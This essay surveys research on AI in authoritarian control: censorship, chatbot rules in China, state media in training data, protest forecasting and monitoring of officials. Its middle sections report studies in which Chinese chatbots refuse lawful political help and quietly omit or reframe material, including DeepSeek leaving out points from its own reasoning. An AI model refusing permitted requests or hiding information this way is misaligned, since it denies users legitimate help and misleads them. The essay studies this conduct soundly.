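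Language models should also be better than keyword filters at recognising coded speech. Chinese users have long evaded these filters with puns, such as "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonious" and is used to mock the official goal of a harmonious society. A language model can often work out such a pun from the rest of the sentence, whereas a filter needs it on its list. Yet companies were still hiring people in 2025 to judge satire and coded references, and many of the job advertisements asked for political acumen. They still need people partly because the party keeps changing what it forbids, and a model cannot learn a new rule from old posts. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes to engineers, which gradually makes it better at this work.

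Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Their evidence comes largely from company product descriptions, regulations and about 100 job advertisements, which show what firms sell and whom they hire but not how accurate the software is. Nobody outside these companies seems to have repeated the 2013 experiment on the new systems.

AI can support flooding too. Since 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies and national achievements. A platform can move such posts up users' feeds and critical ones down without deleting anything, so users may conclude that few people share their complaints. A language model can also write thousands of differently worded posts in the time a paid commenter takes to write a few, and readers would find it hard to tell that they came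 from a single source.

### Rules for Chinese chatbots

Chatbots give governments another way to influence the information people see, because people increasingly read a single chatbot answer instead of searching through many pages. In 2023 China began requiring public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

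A national standard sets test thresholds for the political requirement. It lists 31 categories of risk and requires each developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and fewer than 5% of harmless ones. A companion set of test prompts lists both "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and a question about how citizens can lawfully criticise government policy as violations of socialist values.

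In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

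Pan and Xu think the gap arose because companies restrict their models to comply with the rules, though they note that a comparison of nine models cannot prove this. Chinese models' training on censored text could also have contributed. If it were the whole explanation, however, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, and the language made much less difference than where the developer was based. Weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap either, because the gap was much smaller for less sensitive political topics.

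Chinese chatbots, like the human censors, seem to treat organising as more sensitive than criticism. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place and government named. The four main Chinese models they tested refused 86% of the English-language requests when the activity was in China, and 24% when it was in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

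Across all places, the Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help organising and 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion. They refused more than half of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of requests to write criticism that involved no organising, which is more than one would expect if developers were copying the selective approach King, Pan and Roberts found.

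When Liu and colleagues asked the models to label the requests instead of helping with them, the three that fully cooperated correctly labelled 95% of this criticism as involving no mobilisation. A likely explanation for the refusals is that a company risks punishment if its model answers too much and loses little if it refuses too much. The test prompts in the national standard would also push developers towards refusal. Chinese regulation is unlikely to be the only cause, because American models showed a weaker form of this pattern, refusing 23% of requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

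Models can avoid a political request without openly refusing it. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to the political requests did this, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, seldom refused outright but left out or reframed sensitive material, some of which had appeared in its written reasoning. Unlike an error message, a smooth answer with a gap in it gives the user no reason to look further, so these evasions and omissions may affect beliefs more than an open block does.

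Some restrictions remain when people outside China run Chinese models. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese models hosted by American companies still refused to describe some politically sensitive images. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in Western and Russian models as well as Chinese ones, aimed mainly at each developer's home audience.

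### State media in the training data

A government can influence a chatbot it does not regulate, because developers train their models on text from the open internet, and state media publish a great deal of it for free. China's propaganda department writes some articles itself and has newspapers print them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 of these scripted articles and nearly 200,000 more from an official app. They then looked for long passages from these articles in an open collection of 189 million Chinese-language web documents, of the kind developers use for training.

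Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking official sources.

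The researchers gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, when asked in Chinese about China's government, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. The model originally called China an autocracy but called it a democracy after much more training on the scripted articles.

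The behaviour of commercial models was consistent with this result. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that readers could not tell which was which. Readers judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time, as they would by chance.

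Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are home to most of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and developers do not disclose enough about their training for anyone to trace a particular answer to state media. Together, though, the studies provide good evidence that state media already affect American chatbots' answers.

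This influence could reach people whom censorship misses, such as a Chinese speaker abroad or someone who has got round the firewall to use a foreign chatbot. It also requires no AI industry, so the government of a small country with a compliant press and its own language may benefit without trying. Waight and colleagues think that the effect has been unintentional so far, but that governments now have a reason to publish text to influence the training of AI models. The researchers did not measure whether the more favourable answers changed anyone's opinion of a government, so it remains unknown how much such answers help an incumbent.

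### Access without demand

Making uncensored news easier to reach does not necessarily lead people to read it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free software for getting past the firewall and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those given the software never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites.

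Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by sending them newsletters and quizzes for a few months and paying for correct answers. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They told their roommates only a little of what they learned.

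The students had apparently passed up uncensored news because they did not know it was worth the trouble, not because they disliked it, and censorship itself helps to keep people unaware of its value. They attended elite universities, and people with less education or less English might have responded differently. The results suggest that a ruler can survive many gaps in the firewall as long as most people have no particular reason to use them.

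### Blocks that backfire

Sudden censorship can give people a reason to learn how to evade it. In September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which many people on the mainland used to share photographs. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts traced what its users did next in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Many gave up on Instagram, but the block led millions of others to get software for evading the firewall, which also let them reach sites that China had blocked for years. Some joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and began following Chinese activists, though they had shown little interest in politics before.

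China normally avoids this problem by offering domestic substitutes for the foreign platforms it blocks. King and colleagues point out that the firewall did little to stop people from expressing themselves, because those who could not use Facebook or Twitter had similar Chinese sites, which the government could censor selectively. In a country without popular domestic platforms, blocking foreign ones cuts people off from their messages, customers and entertainment all at once, and everyone notices immediately.

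On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, for failing to register with the authorities. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Thousands of them protested in Kathmandu on 8 September, and police shot into the crowds, killing 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests grew, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day.

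The ban was probably not the main cause of his fall. Corruption had already made people angry, and the shootings did much to turn a protest into an uprising. But the ban gave people with many different complaints the same grievance at the same time, which helped them coordinate, something censors normally try to make harder. TikTok had registered and stayed online, so the protesters also kept one of their best ways of reaching each other. Software that quietly buried the posts about politicians' children would have given them much less to unite over.

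## Forecasting unrest and the ruler's information problem

Nepal's government fell within a week of blocking 26 online platforms, which it presumably did not expect. Any government can misjudge how angry people are, but one that punishes criticism has the most trouble finding out. AI that forecasts protests or identifies their likely organisers might give such a government this information without the elections and newspapers that normally provide it.

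### Why repressive rulers know so little

The term "dictator's dilemma" comes from the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), Wintrobe gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his playing on the lyre. Greek cities sent Nero all their prizes for lyre playing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

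Fear also keeps citizens from learning what others really want. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one really wants because of social or political pressure. He argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that it can make a government look unshakeable until a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition brings it down.

Suppose ten people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, two will join if they see two people protesting, and the other seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. One person protests and nobody follows. Now suppose that one of the two who needed to see two protesters becomes willing to join after seeing just one. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until all ten are protesting. An honest secret poll would have found ten opponents in both cases. To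 predict the outcome, the ruler would need to know how many protesters each person needs to see before joining, and people may not know this about themselves.

In late 1989 Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled to support him. It jeered, to his visible shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, use a simple model to ask when a ruler should believe a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, while an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that he was popular to begin with, then after hearing cheers:

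P(popular | cheers) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of being popular, and crowds always cheer a popular ruler. In a mild regime, where crowds cheer an unpopular ruler 10% of the time, cheers raise the chance that he is popular to 91%. In a harsh regime, where they cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, cheers raise it only to 53%. The ruler can then mobilise his security forces, which costs money and may be unnecessary, or do nothing and risk being overthrown.

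Wintrobe's conclusion that more power makes a ruler less secure does not always follow. In the model, a very repressive ruler mobilises his forces whatever the crowd does, because they are already on the payroll and using them costs little. Rulers of moderately repressive states may instead gamble that the cheers are sincere, as Ceaușescu did.

### What elections and newspapers reveal

Voters have little reason to lie in a secret ballot, since nobody can see their choices and punish them. A free press reports failures that local officials would prefer to hide from the central government. Protests add evidence of how much people care about an issue, since marchers give up a day to take part. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016) point out in *EMBERS at 4 years*, an account of a system for forecasting unrest, that elections rarely concern a single issue and that answering a poll takes little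 effort.

Autocrats look for other ways to learn what the public thinks without letting the public learn it too. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, notes that they run opinion polls that only officials see and set up petition systems. China's tolerance of much online criticism may serve the same purpose.

Some also hold elections that they manage but could lose. In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, these elections help the ruler mainly by persuading the opposition. If he wins a vote that was not entirely rigged, his opponents conclude that he may really be popular and decide not to challenge him.

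A private AI forecast might tell the ruler when he needs to mobilise, but his opponents would not see it, and would have little reason to believe it if he published it. It also gives citizens no way to remove him if he ignores what they want. AI can therefore replace, at most, the role elections play in informing the government.

### Forecasting protests in Latin America

Muthiah and colleagues describe EMBERS, a system funded by an American intelligence research agency. From November 2012, it issued daily warnings about protests in ten Latin American countries. Each warning gave a date, a place, the group likely to protest, their reason and a probability. The software used news, blogs, tweets, food prices, exchange rates and data on the use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously. One of its five models looked for announcements of planned protests, and others looked for patterns such as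 a rise in the use of certain words on Twitter.

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that 69% of the system's warnings in one month matched a protest, and that it had warned of 82% of the protests that occurred. By the third year, these figures were 87% and 79%, and warnings came almost ten days ahead on average. The researchers issued the warnings in advance, and a separate organisation, MITRE, checked them against protests reported in newspapers. This makes the results more convincing than those of the many studies that "predict" events after they happen.

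The scoring was generous, however. Under the basic rules, a match required only the right country and a date within a week of the protest, and these countries together had hundreds of protests a month. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened. It is fairer to compare EMBERS with a simple forecast based on how often protests had occurred in the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher than that forecast on a four-point scale covering date, place, group and reason. The gap grew to a full point when a match also had to be within 300 km of the right city.

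EMBERS worked best when people announced their plans. In June 2013 a rise in Brazilian bus fares from R$3 to R$3.20 set off the country's largest protests in decades. The system missed the start of the protests but tracked their growth and spread well. About 68% of its warnings in that period came from the model that searched for such announcements.

Some later failures were technical. The system underestimated the Brazilian protests of March 2015 partly because its rules for reading dates, which its developers had translated from Spanish into Portuguese, did not work properly. In Mexico it failed to recognise the hashtag #1Dmx as a reference to 1 December. A current language model would have little trouble with either. But it would still be difficult to predict which of many grievances will bring people out, and on which day. Kuran's theory describes this difficulty, and Muthiah and colleagues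 similarly distinguish planned protests from spontaneous ones, whose causes may be well known but whose timing is not.

General-purpose language models now make forecasts too. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about future events, the best human forecasters were still modestly ahead of the best models in October 2025. The models were catching up quickly and have improved greatly since, so they may now be level or ahead. But the test covers conflict and protest alongside subjects such as share prices and economic statistics, so a good overall score does not show that a model can predict the start of an uprising.

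We also can't infer from the Latin American results how well a forecaster would work in a dictatorship, where organisers have good reason not to post the date and place of a protest on Facebook.

### Warnings that help people

Advance warning of trouble often benefits everyone. If rainfall, harvest and price data show that a district will run short of food, aid agencies can send supplies before families sell their animals and tools. Warnings of conflict give mediators and peacekeepers time to act, and civilians time to leave. The EMBERS team also forecast influenza and rare diseases. Food shortages are easier to forecast than revolts in one respect, because nobody can hide a drought from satellites, although officials may still hide a bad harvest.

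Forecasts of protest can also be benign. A government that had foreseen the anger over Brazilian bus fares could have cancelled the increase, which would have earned it some support. It could also have used the same forecast to arrest the organisers, which would have helped to entrench it.

Muthiah and colleagues suggest that better information could help dictatorships end peacefully. Authoritarian governments in Chile, Brazil, Uruguay and several other Latin American countries negotiated their exit from power without a civil war, and rulers who know how unpopular they are may be more willing to do the same. This is plausible, but the best-known cases involved public defeats. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland, whose allies abandoned them after they lost a vote. Those allies would have learned nothing from a private forecast, which might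 also have given either ruler time for a crackdown.

### The calibration dilemma

Forecasting that a city will see protests is different from predicting who will organise them. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that attempts to predict organisers across a whole population face a "calibration dilemma". A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. If the threshold is too low, the system flags too many harmless people (false positives), which causes anger. If it is too high, the system misses too many real threats (false negatives), which leaves opponents free to organise.

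Serious opponents are rare, so it is hard for the ruler to identify them without wrongly flagging many other people. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government. At a loose setting, the system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while at a strict setting it catches 50% of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.

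| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Organisers missed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Other people flagged | about 1 million | about 10,000 |
| Organisers as a share of those flagged | about 1 in 112 | about 1 in 3 |

The loose setting would commonly be called 99% accurate, yet more than 99% of the people it flags are harmless. If the police treat everyone it flags as a suspect, most citizens will probably know someone the police have bothered for no reason. The strict setting avoids most of this but leaves half the organisers undetected.

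Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at narrower tasks, such as confirming the identity of someone already on file or sorting leads for an officer to read. They also think a reputation for seeing everything makes people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. They consider this obedience fragile because it hides people's grievances from the government and may vanish once the system visibly fails.

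### Tightening and loosening in China

The two political scientists expect the dilemma to produce "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control at a sensitive moment, provokes a backlash, loosens abruptly and then tightens again when it sees a new threat. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could confine someone to their home, often without an explanation or a workable way to appeal.

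In June 2022, bank customers in Henan province who had lost access to their savings tried to travel to Zhengzhou to protest and found that their health codes had turned red. Patricia Thornton puts the number of depositors who reported suspicious changes at 1,317. After a national outcry, the authorities reprimanded officials and repeated that the codes were only for pandemic control. That August, a Henan county of 700,000 people imposed code-based controls on its whole population, then backed down after complaints online, according to Sixth Tone's *Mass Red, Yellow Health Codes Confuse Henan County Residents* (2022). In November, protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, but it also punished some of the protesters.

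These events show tightening, backlash and retreat, but they are weak evidence about prediction. The health code was meant to estimate the risk of infection, not of dissent. Officials turned the depositors' codes red because the depositors intended to protest, so they were not false positives. The government also had other reasons to end the restrictions, including their economic cost and a virus that they could no longer contain. The case does show that a system covering everyone can give people across a country the same complaint at once.

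China's government now monitors some of the settings. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation software could sway public opinion have had to file details of it with the internet regulator and report changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian read these filings as a sign of a continual struggle over how much error to tolerate, but the filings could equally be a sign that the government is learning to manage its errors.

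### How repression spoils the data

The arithmetic above takes the error rates as given, but Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes them worse, and calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People who expect punishment censor themselves, so the data a government collects contain few examples of dissent, and AI trained on them recognises it poorly.

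Yang tested how repression affects the accuracy of AI used for censorship. Farrell describes how Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese company had used. Accuracy fell as repression rose, especially in political crises, when the government needs it most. In a crisis, people begin saying things they had kept to themselves, and the model's training data contains few similar posts. Adding more censored data barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which was uncensored, improved it considerably. A repressive government may therefore depend on freer societies for its training data.

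Data from foreign platforms are only a partial remedy. The activist Nathan Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that Chinese users at home rely on puns and references that people on those platforms may never use. He also notes that in simulations, imported data did not fully make up for the gap.

Officials also distort the data. A local police chief has reason to suppress alerts if the central government rewards calm, and to invent them if it rewards vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that software can make this worse by turning bad reports into authoritative-looking scores. A ruler who asked a chatbot about the public mood might also get back some of his own propaganda, because developers train chatbots on text that includes a lot of state media.

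Yang's evidence is about recognising sensitive posts, and it may not extend to the other data a state can collect. Someone who praises the party in every message still has to travel, buy things and meet friends, and a year of movements is harder to fake than a post. Today's language models have also been trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text, which may already provide much of the benefit that Yang got from Twitter. The data problem is probably most serious when a government wants to know what people privately think, and least serious when it wants to know whom a known dissident has been meeting.

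### Can better AI escape the dilemma?

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". They are right about a perfect one, but a better system can still reduce both missed organisers and false alarms, even though adjusting the settings of any given system reduces one only by increasing the other. If a new model caught 90% of the organisers while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of everyone else, the police would have a list of about 19,000 names, including 9,000 organisers. This is mathematically possible, but whether real data contain enough information to allow it is an empirical question, and people who know what the system looks for will try to evade detection.

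The state can also check flagged people again before arresting anyone. Suppose the loose setting flags about a million people, and a second check keeps 90% of the organisers and 1% of the others. That leaves 8,100 organisers and about 10,000 harmless people. The strict setting flagged as many harmless people but caught only 5,000 organisers.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Both might flag a charity worker who travels a lot and meets many people, and both might miss a careful organiser. To improve on the first check, the second has to use different information, such as an informant's report or a search of someone's phone.

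A state could afford such follow-up. If an officer spent an hour on each flagged person, a million cases would occupy about 500 officers for a year, which is not many for a country of that size. AI agents could do much of the reading for less. Law cites leaked documents on surveillance systems that China exports. In these systems, software flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide what to do next. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian adds that even a correct flag is little use if the people who have to act on it shirk or disobey.

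The dilemma also depends on how much the ruler minds each kind of error. In the example, moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 4,000 more organisers and wrongly flags about 990,000 more people. That is worthwhile for a ruler who thinks missing one organiser is at least 250 times as bad as flagging one harmless person. A prime minister facing an election would presumably not make that trade. A ruler who believes that a single organiser could start a revolution might make it gladly, particularly if a flag only means that software secretly reads the person's messages, since people can't resent surveillance they don't know about.

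Some governments will accept many false positives, as China's did in Xinjiang. Iran's street cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Iran's case supports their view that AI does not prevent revolts, but it also shows that a ruler willing to kill on that scale can survive without accurate predictions.

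Yet indiscriminate punishment has a drawback even for a ruler who fears no election. If loyal people are punished about as often as disloyal ones, loyalty no longer protects anyone, and opposing the ruler becomes less dangerous relative to staying loyal. A ruler who can tell the two groups apart gets more obedience for the same amount of force. He therefore has good reason to want better AI, even if he can tolerate its errors.

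### Evidence that could settle the argument

The most useful evidence would be a record of warnings that a security service made in advance, scored the way MITRE scored EMBERS's warnings, with spontaneous protests counted separately from planned ones. If governments with advanced AI are surprised by the first day of spontaneous protests as often as other governments are, the sceptics are right about forecasting. The study linking facial recognition to less unrest in Chinese prefectures does not settle this, because police can use the technology to identify and deter protesters without predicting anything.

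Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with current language models and with data on people's movements and contacts as well as their posts. If accuracy no longer fell as repression rose, the data problem would look much less fundamental. Researchers with access to a system's scores could also, in principle, measure backlash. They could compare people just above the threshold for being flagged with people just below it, who should otherwise be very similar, and see whether those flagged became more likely to complain, protest or leave the country. If they did not, a ruler would have less reason to worry about false positives.

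Rulers' own behaviour may be the easiest evidence to observe. An autocrat who trusted AI to gauge public opinion would have less need for secret polls and petition offices. If governments with the best surveillance keep paying for these, they probably don't believe that AI has solved their information problem. Managed elections are a poorer guide, because a ruler may hold them to persuade his opponents even when he already knows what people think.

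## Monitoring and replacing officials who could refuse

A ruler who knows who is organising against him still needs officials to arrest them. Those officials may refuse, work slowly or warn the suspects, and he needs other people to punish officials who do. AI could reduce this dependence by identifying disloyal officials or by doing officials' work itself.

### Why rulers need other people

Selectorate theory describes whom a leader has to keep happy. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the selectorate as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is the voters and the winning coalition is just enough of them to carry the Electoral College.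 In a dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few hundred generals, security chiefs and businessmen.

Two of the theory's creators explain in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022) that a leader always has a rival who wants the job, so he has to pay each member of his coalition just enough to stop them from defecting. The rival can make them a generous offer, but cannot credibly promise to keep them in his coalition once he has won.

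Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to give away and needs 100 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000. A rival who replaced him could give each of his own 100 supporters $1 million. If the rival might choose anyone, a current supporter has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, so defecting is worth $10,000 on average. The ruler can keep all 100 supporters by paying each slightly more than that, or just over $1 million in total. If he needed 5,000 supporters, defecting would still be worth $10,000 to each of them (half a chance of $20,000), but keeping them all would cost $50 million. This calculation leaves out any lump sum the rival pays for help with the takeover.

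Leaders prefer to depend on a small coalition of supporters, while people outside the coalition do better when it is large. A ruler with 100 supporters can buy their loyalty with private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. With millions of supporters, providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads, is cheaper. If AI could do the work of half the people a ruler depends on, he would have fewer supporters to pay and less reason to provide for everyone else. Critics of this theory object that powerful supporters often have their own sources of influence, so they may survive the ruler's fall and be harder to buy.

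Rulers also need obedience from people who have no say in choosing them, above all soldiers. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that the police and secret services handle everyday repression but have too few people to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so a dictator needs the army to do it. But the weapons and privileges that allow soldiers to crush the opposition also allow them to turn on him.

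Tunisia's President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali tried to avoid this danger by keeping the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed his police in January 2011, the army chief, General Rachid Ammar, defied orders to help them, and Ben Ali fled the country. If a ruler makes the army powerful, it can force its demands on the government. In Cuba in 1936, the president vetoed a bill that would have given the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach the president, and it did so because it feared a coup.

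Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the public is moderate, and finds support in data on many countries. A ruler who faces little unrest can do without the military, while one who faces a great deal has to give it whatever it wants. Between these extremes, the ruler and the military test how far they can push each other, and sometimes one pushes too far and the military intervenes. According to figures cited by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), the military played a part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

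Security agencies that stop opponents from organising create a similar problem. In the formal model in *Preventive Repression* (2018), their agents can use political influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler. Svolik quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a despot might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler would not have to win over machines that did the guards' work.

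### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which can vote to demand an end to martial law. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, sent troops there but says he defied the defence minister's order to drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

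I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes other refusals. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers and track down the politicians, journalists and judges on a list. The legal director of one army corps reported that an order to set up a joint operations room with the police was illegal. Her corps sent no troops, though others did.

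Soldiers sent to the election commission resisted less openly. The Korea Times (2024) reports that they stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store and left without removing any servers. By 1 a.m. the Assembly had voted 190 to 0 to revoke the decree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the soldiers withdrew. A vote alone might not have been enough. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that an earlier president ignored such a vote in 1952.

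Officials and soldiers only had to move slowly enough for the lawmakers to meet, even if some of them did not refuse orders. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the Assembly could not have held its vote if the special forces' helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier. It credits field commanders with the delays and says that generals tried to carry out most of the president's illegal orders.

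Some of these accounts may be self-serving. Once the attempt had failed, everyone involved had good reason to say they had resisted it, and Kwak gave his account on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel. Still, the lawmakers voted and the servers stayed where they were. Fear may have mattered as well as conscience. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests the troops may have moved slowly because they knew participants in earlier coups had been prosecuted.

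### Identifying disloyal officials

Officials' freedom to delay or refuse orders, known as bureaucratic autonomy, depends partly on leaders being unable to tell whether an official is obstructing them. A president in his office, for example, cannot easily distinguish a unit stalling at a convenience store from one stuck in traffic. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe their preferences or behaviour, and that AI is weakening this protection. Governments now gather more information about their own staff, and AI can combine and search files once held in separate systems. Drawing on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

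Suppose a newspaper publishes a memo that 400 officials had permission to read. The document system shows that 60 of them opened it that month. Printer records reduce the list to 12, and office phone records show that two of the 12 had called the newspaper. Investigators with enough time could always do this for an important leak. Software that already has all the records could do it for every leak, and could also list people who complain about the leader or take unusually long to carry out his orders.

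The Trump administration seems to have made early attempts to use AI on its own workforce. In January 2025 it emailed federal employees telling them to return to the office and accept cuts, or resign. Rozenshtein says that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used a Meta AI model to classify the replies. DOGE later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that a model able to do this could also detect dissent, and that the Constitution would permit most such monitoring because federal employees have limited privacy in their work messages.

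The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith discussed these claims with Rozenshtein in December 2025, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Rozenshtein was more cautious then. He called DOGE largely a "shambles" and said he was relying on press reports and did not know how far it had got with the weekly emails.

A more direct allegation concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told managers there that DOGE was using AI to monitor Microsoft Teams and other communication software, partly to find language hostile to Trump or Musk. "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do," one manager reportedly warned. Reuters could not confirm the monitoring. The EPA replied that it was not using AI in personnel decisions made with DOGE, but did not directly say whether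 it was monitoring staff. The privacy organisation EPIC (2025) began investigating this allegation and a similar one about the Department of Veterans Affairs.

This is weak evidence of what AI can detect, but believing they are monitored can change how employees behave even if the software is poor or doesn't exist. The EPA had put nearly 600 employees on leave since January. An employee who had seen colleagues put on leave and then heard the manager's warning would probably hesitate to write that an order looked illegal.

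Scoring a whole workforce for loyalty would produce many false positives, as scoring a whole population does. But an employer can act on weaker evidence than a court, and a leader may not mind losing some loyal staff if he can replace them, though he would lose their skills and experience. As *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out, bureaucrats and party loyalists also have incentives to manipulate the measures. Officials could praise the leader in their messages and save their doubts for conversations outside the office. They would also become less willing to report that a policy was failing, so the leader would face the dictator's dilemma within his own government.

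Some monitoring of officials protects the public. Search logs can reveal a police officer looking up a politician's address, and payment records can reveal a clerk stealing benefits. Permanent records can also expose officials who obey illegal orders. During the 2024 martial law attempt in South Korea, a live map of every unit would have shown the president which soldiers were stalling, but it would also have given prosecutors a record of those who obeyed. Soldiers who think a takeover may fail have reason to fear prosecution for obeying as well as punishment for stalling. Monitoring therefore helps a leader most when officials expect him to stay in power and control the records.

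### A president's preferences in every office

Disobedience is only one limit on a president's control over the government. Another is that most of the US executive's roughly three million civilian employees don't know what the president thinks about their work. Rozenshtein quotes President Harry Truman, who predicted in 1952 that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened.

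Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve this problem by serving as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would run memos and recommendations through it to check them against his priorities. White House staff would regularly show the president a few of the model's decisions and use his reactions to correct it. According to Rozenshtein, even the most diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential opinion on a wetland permit or the labelling of organic food.

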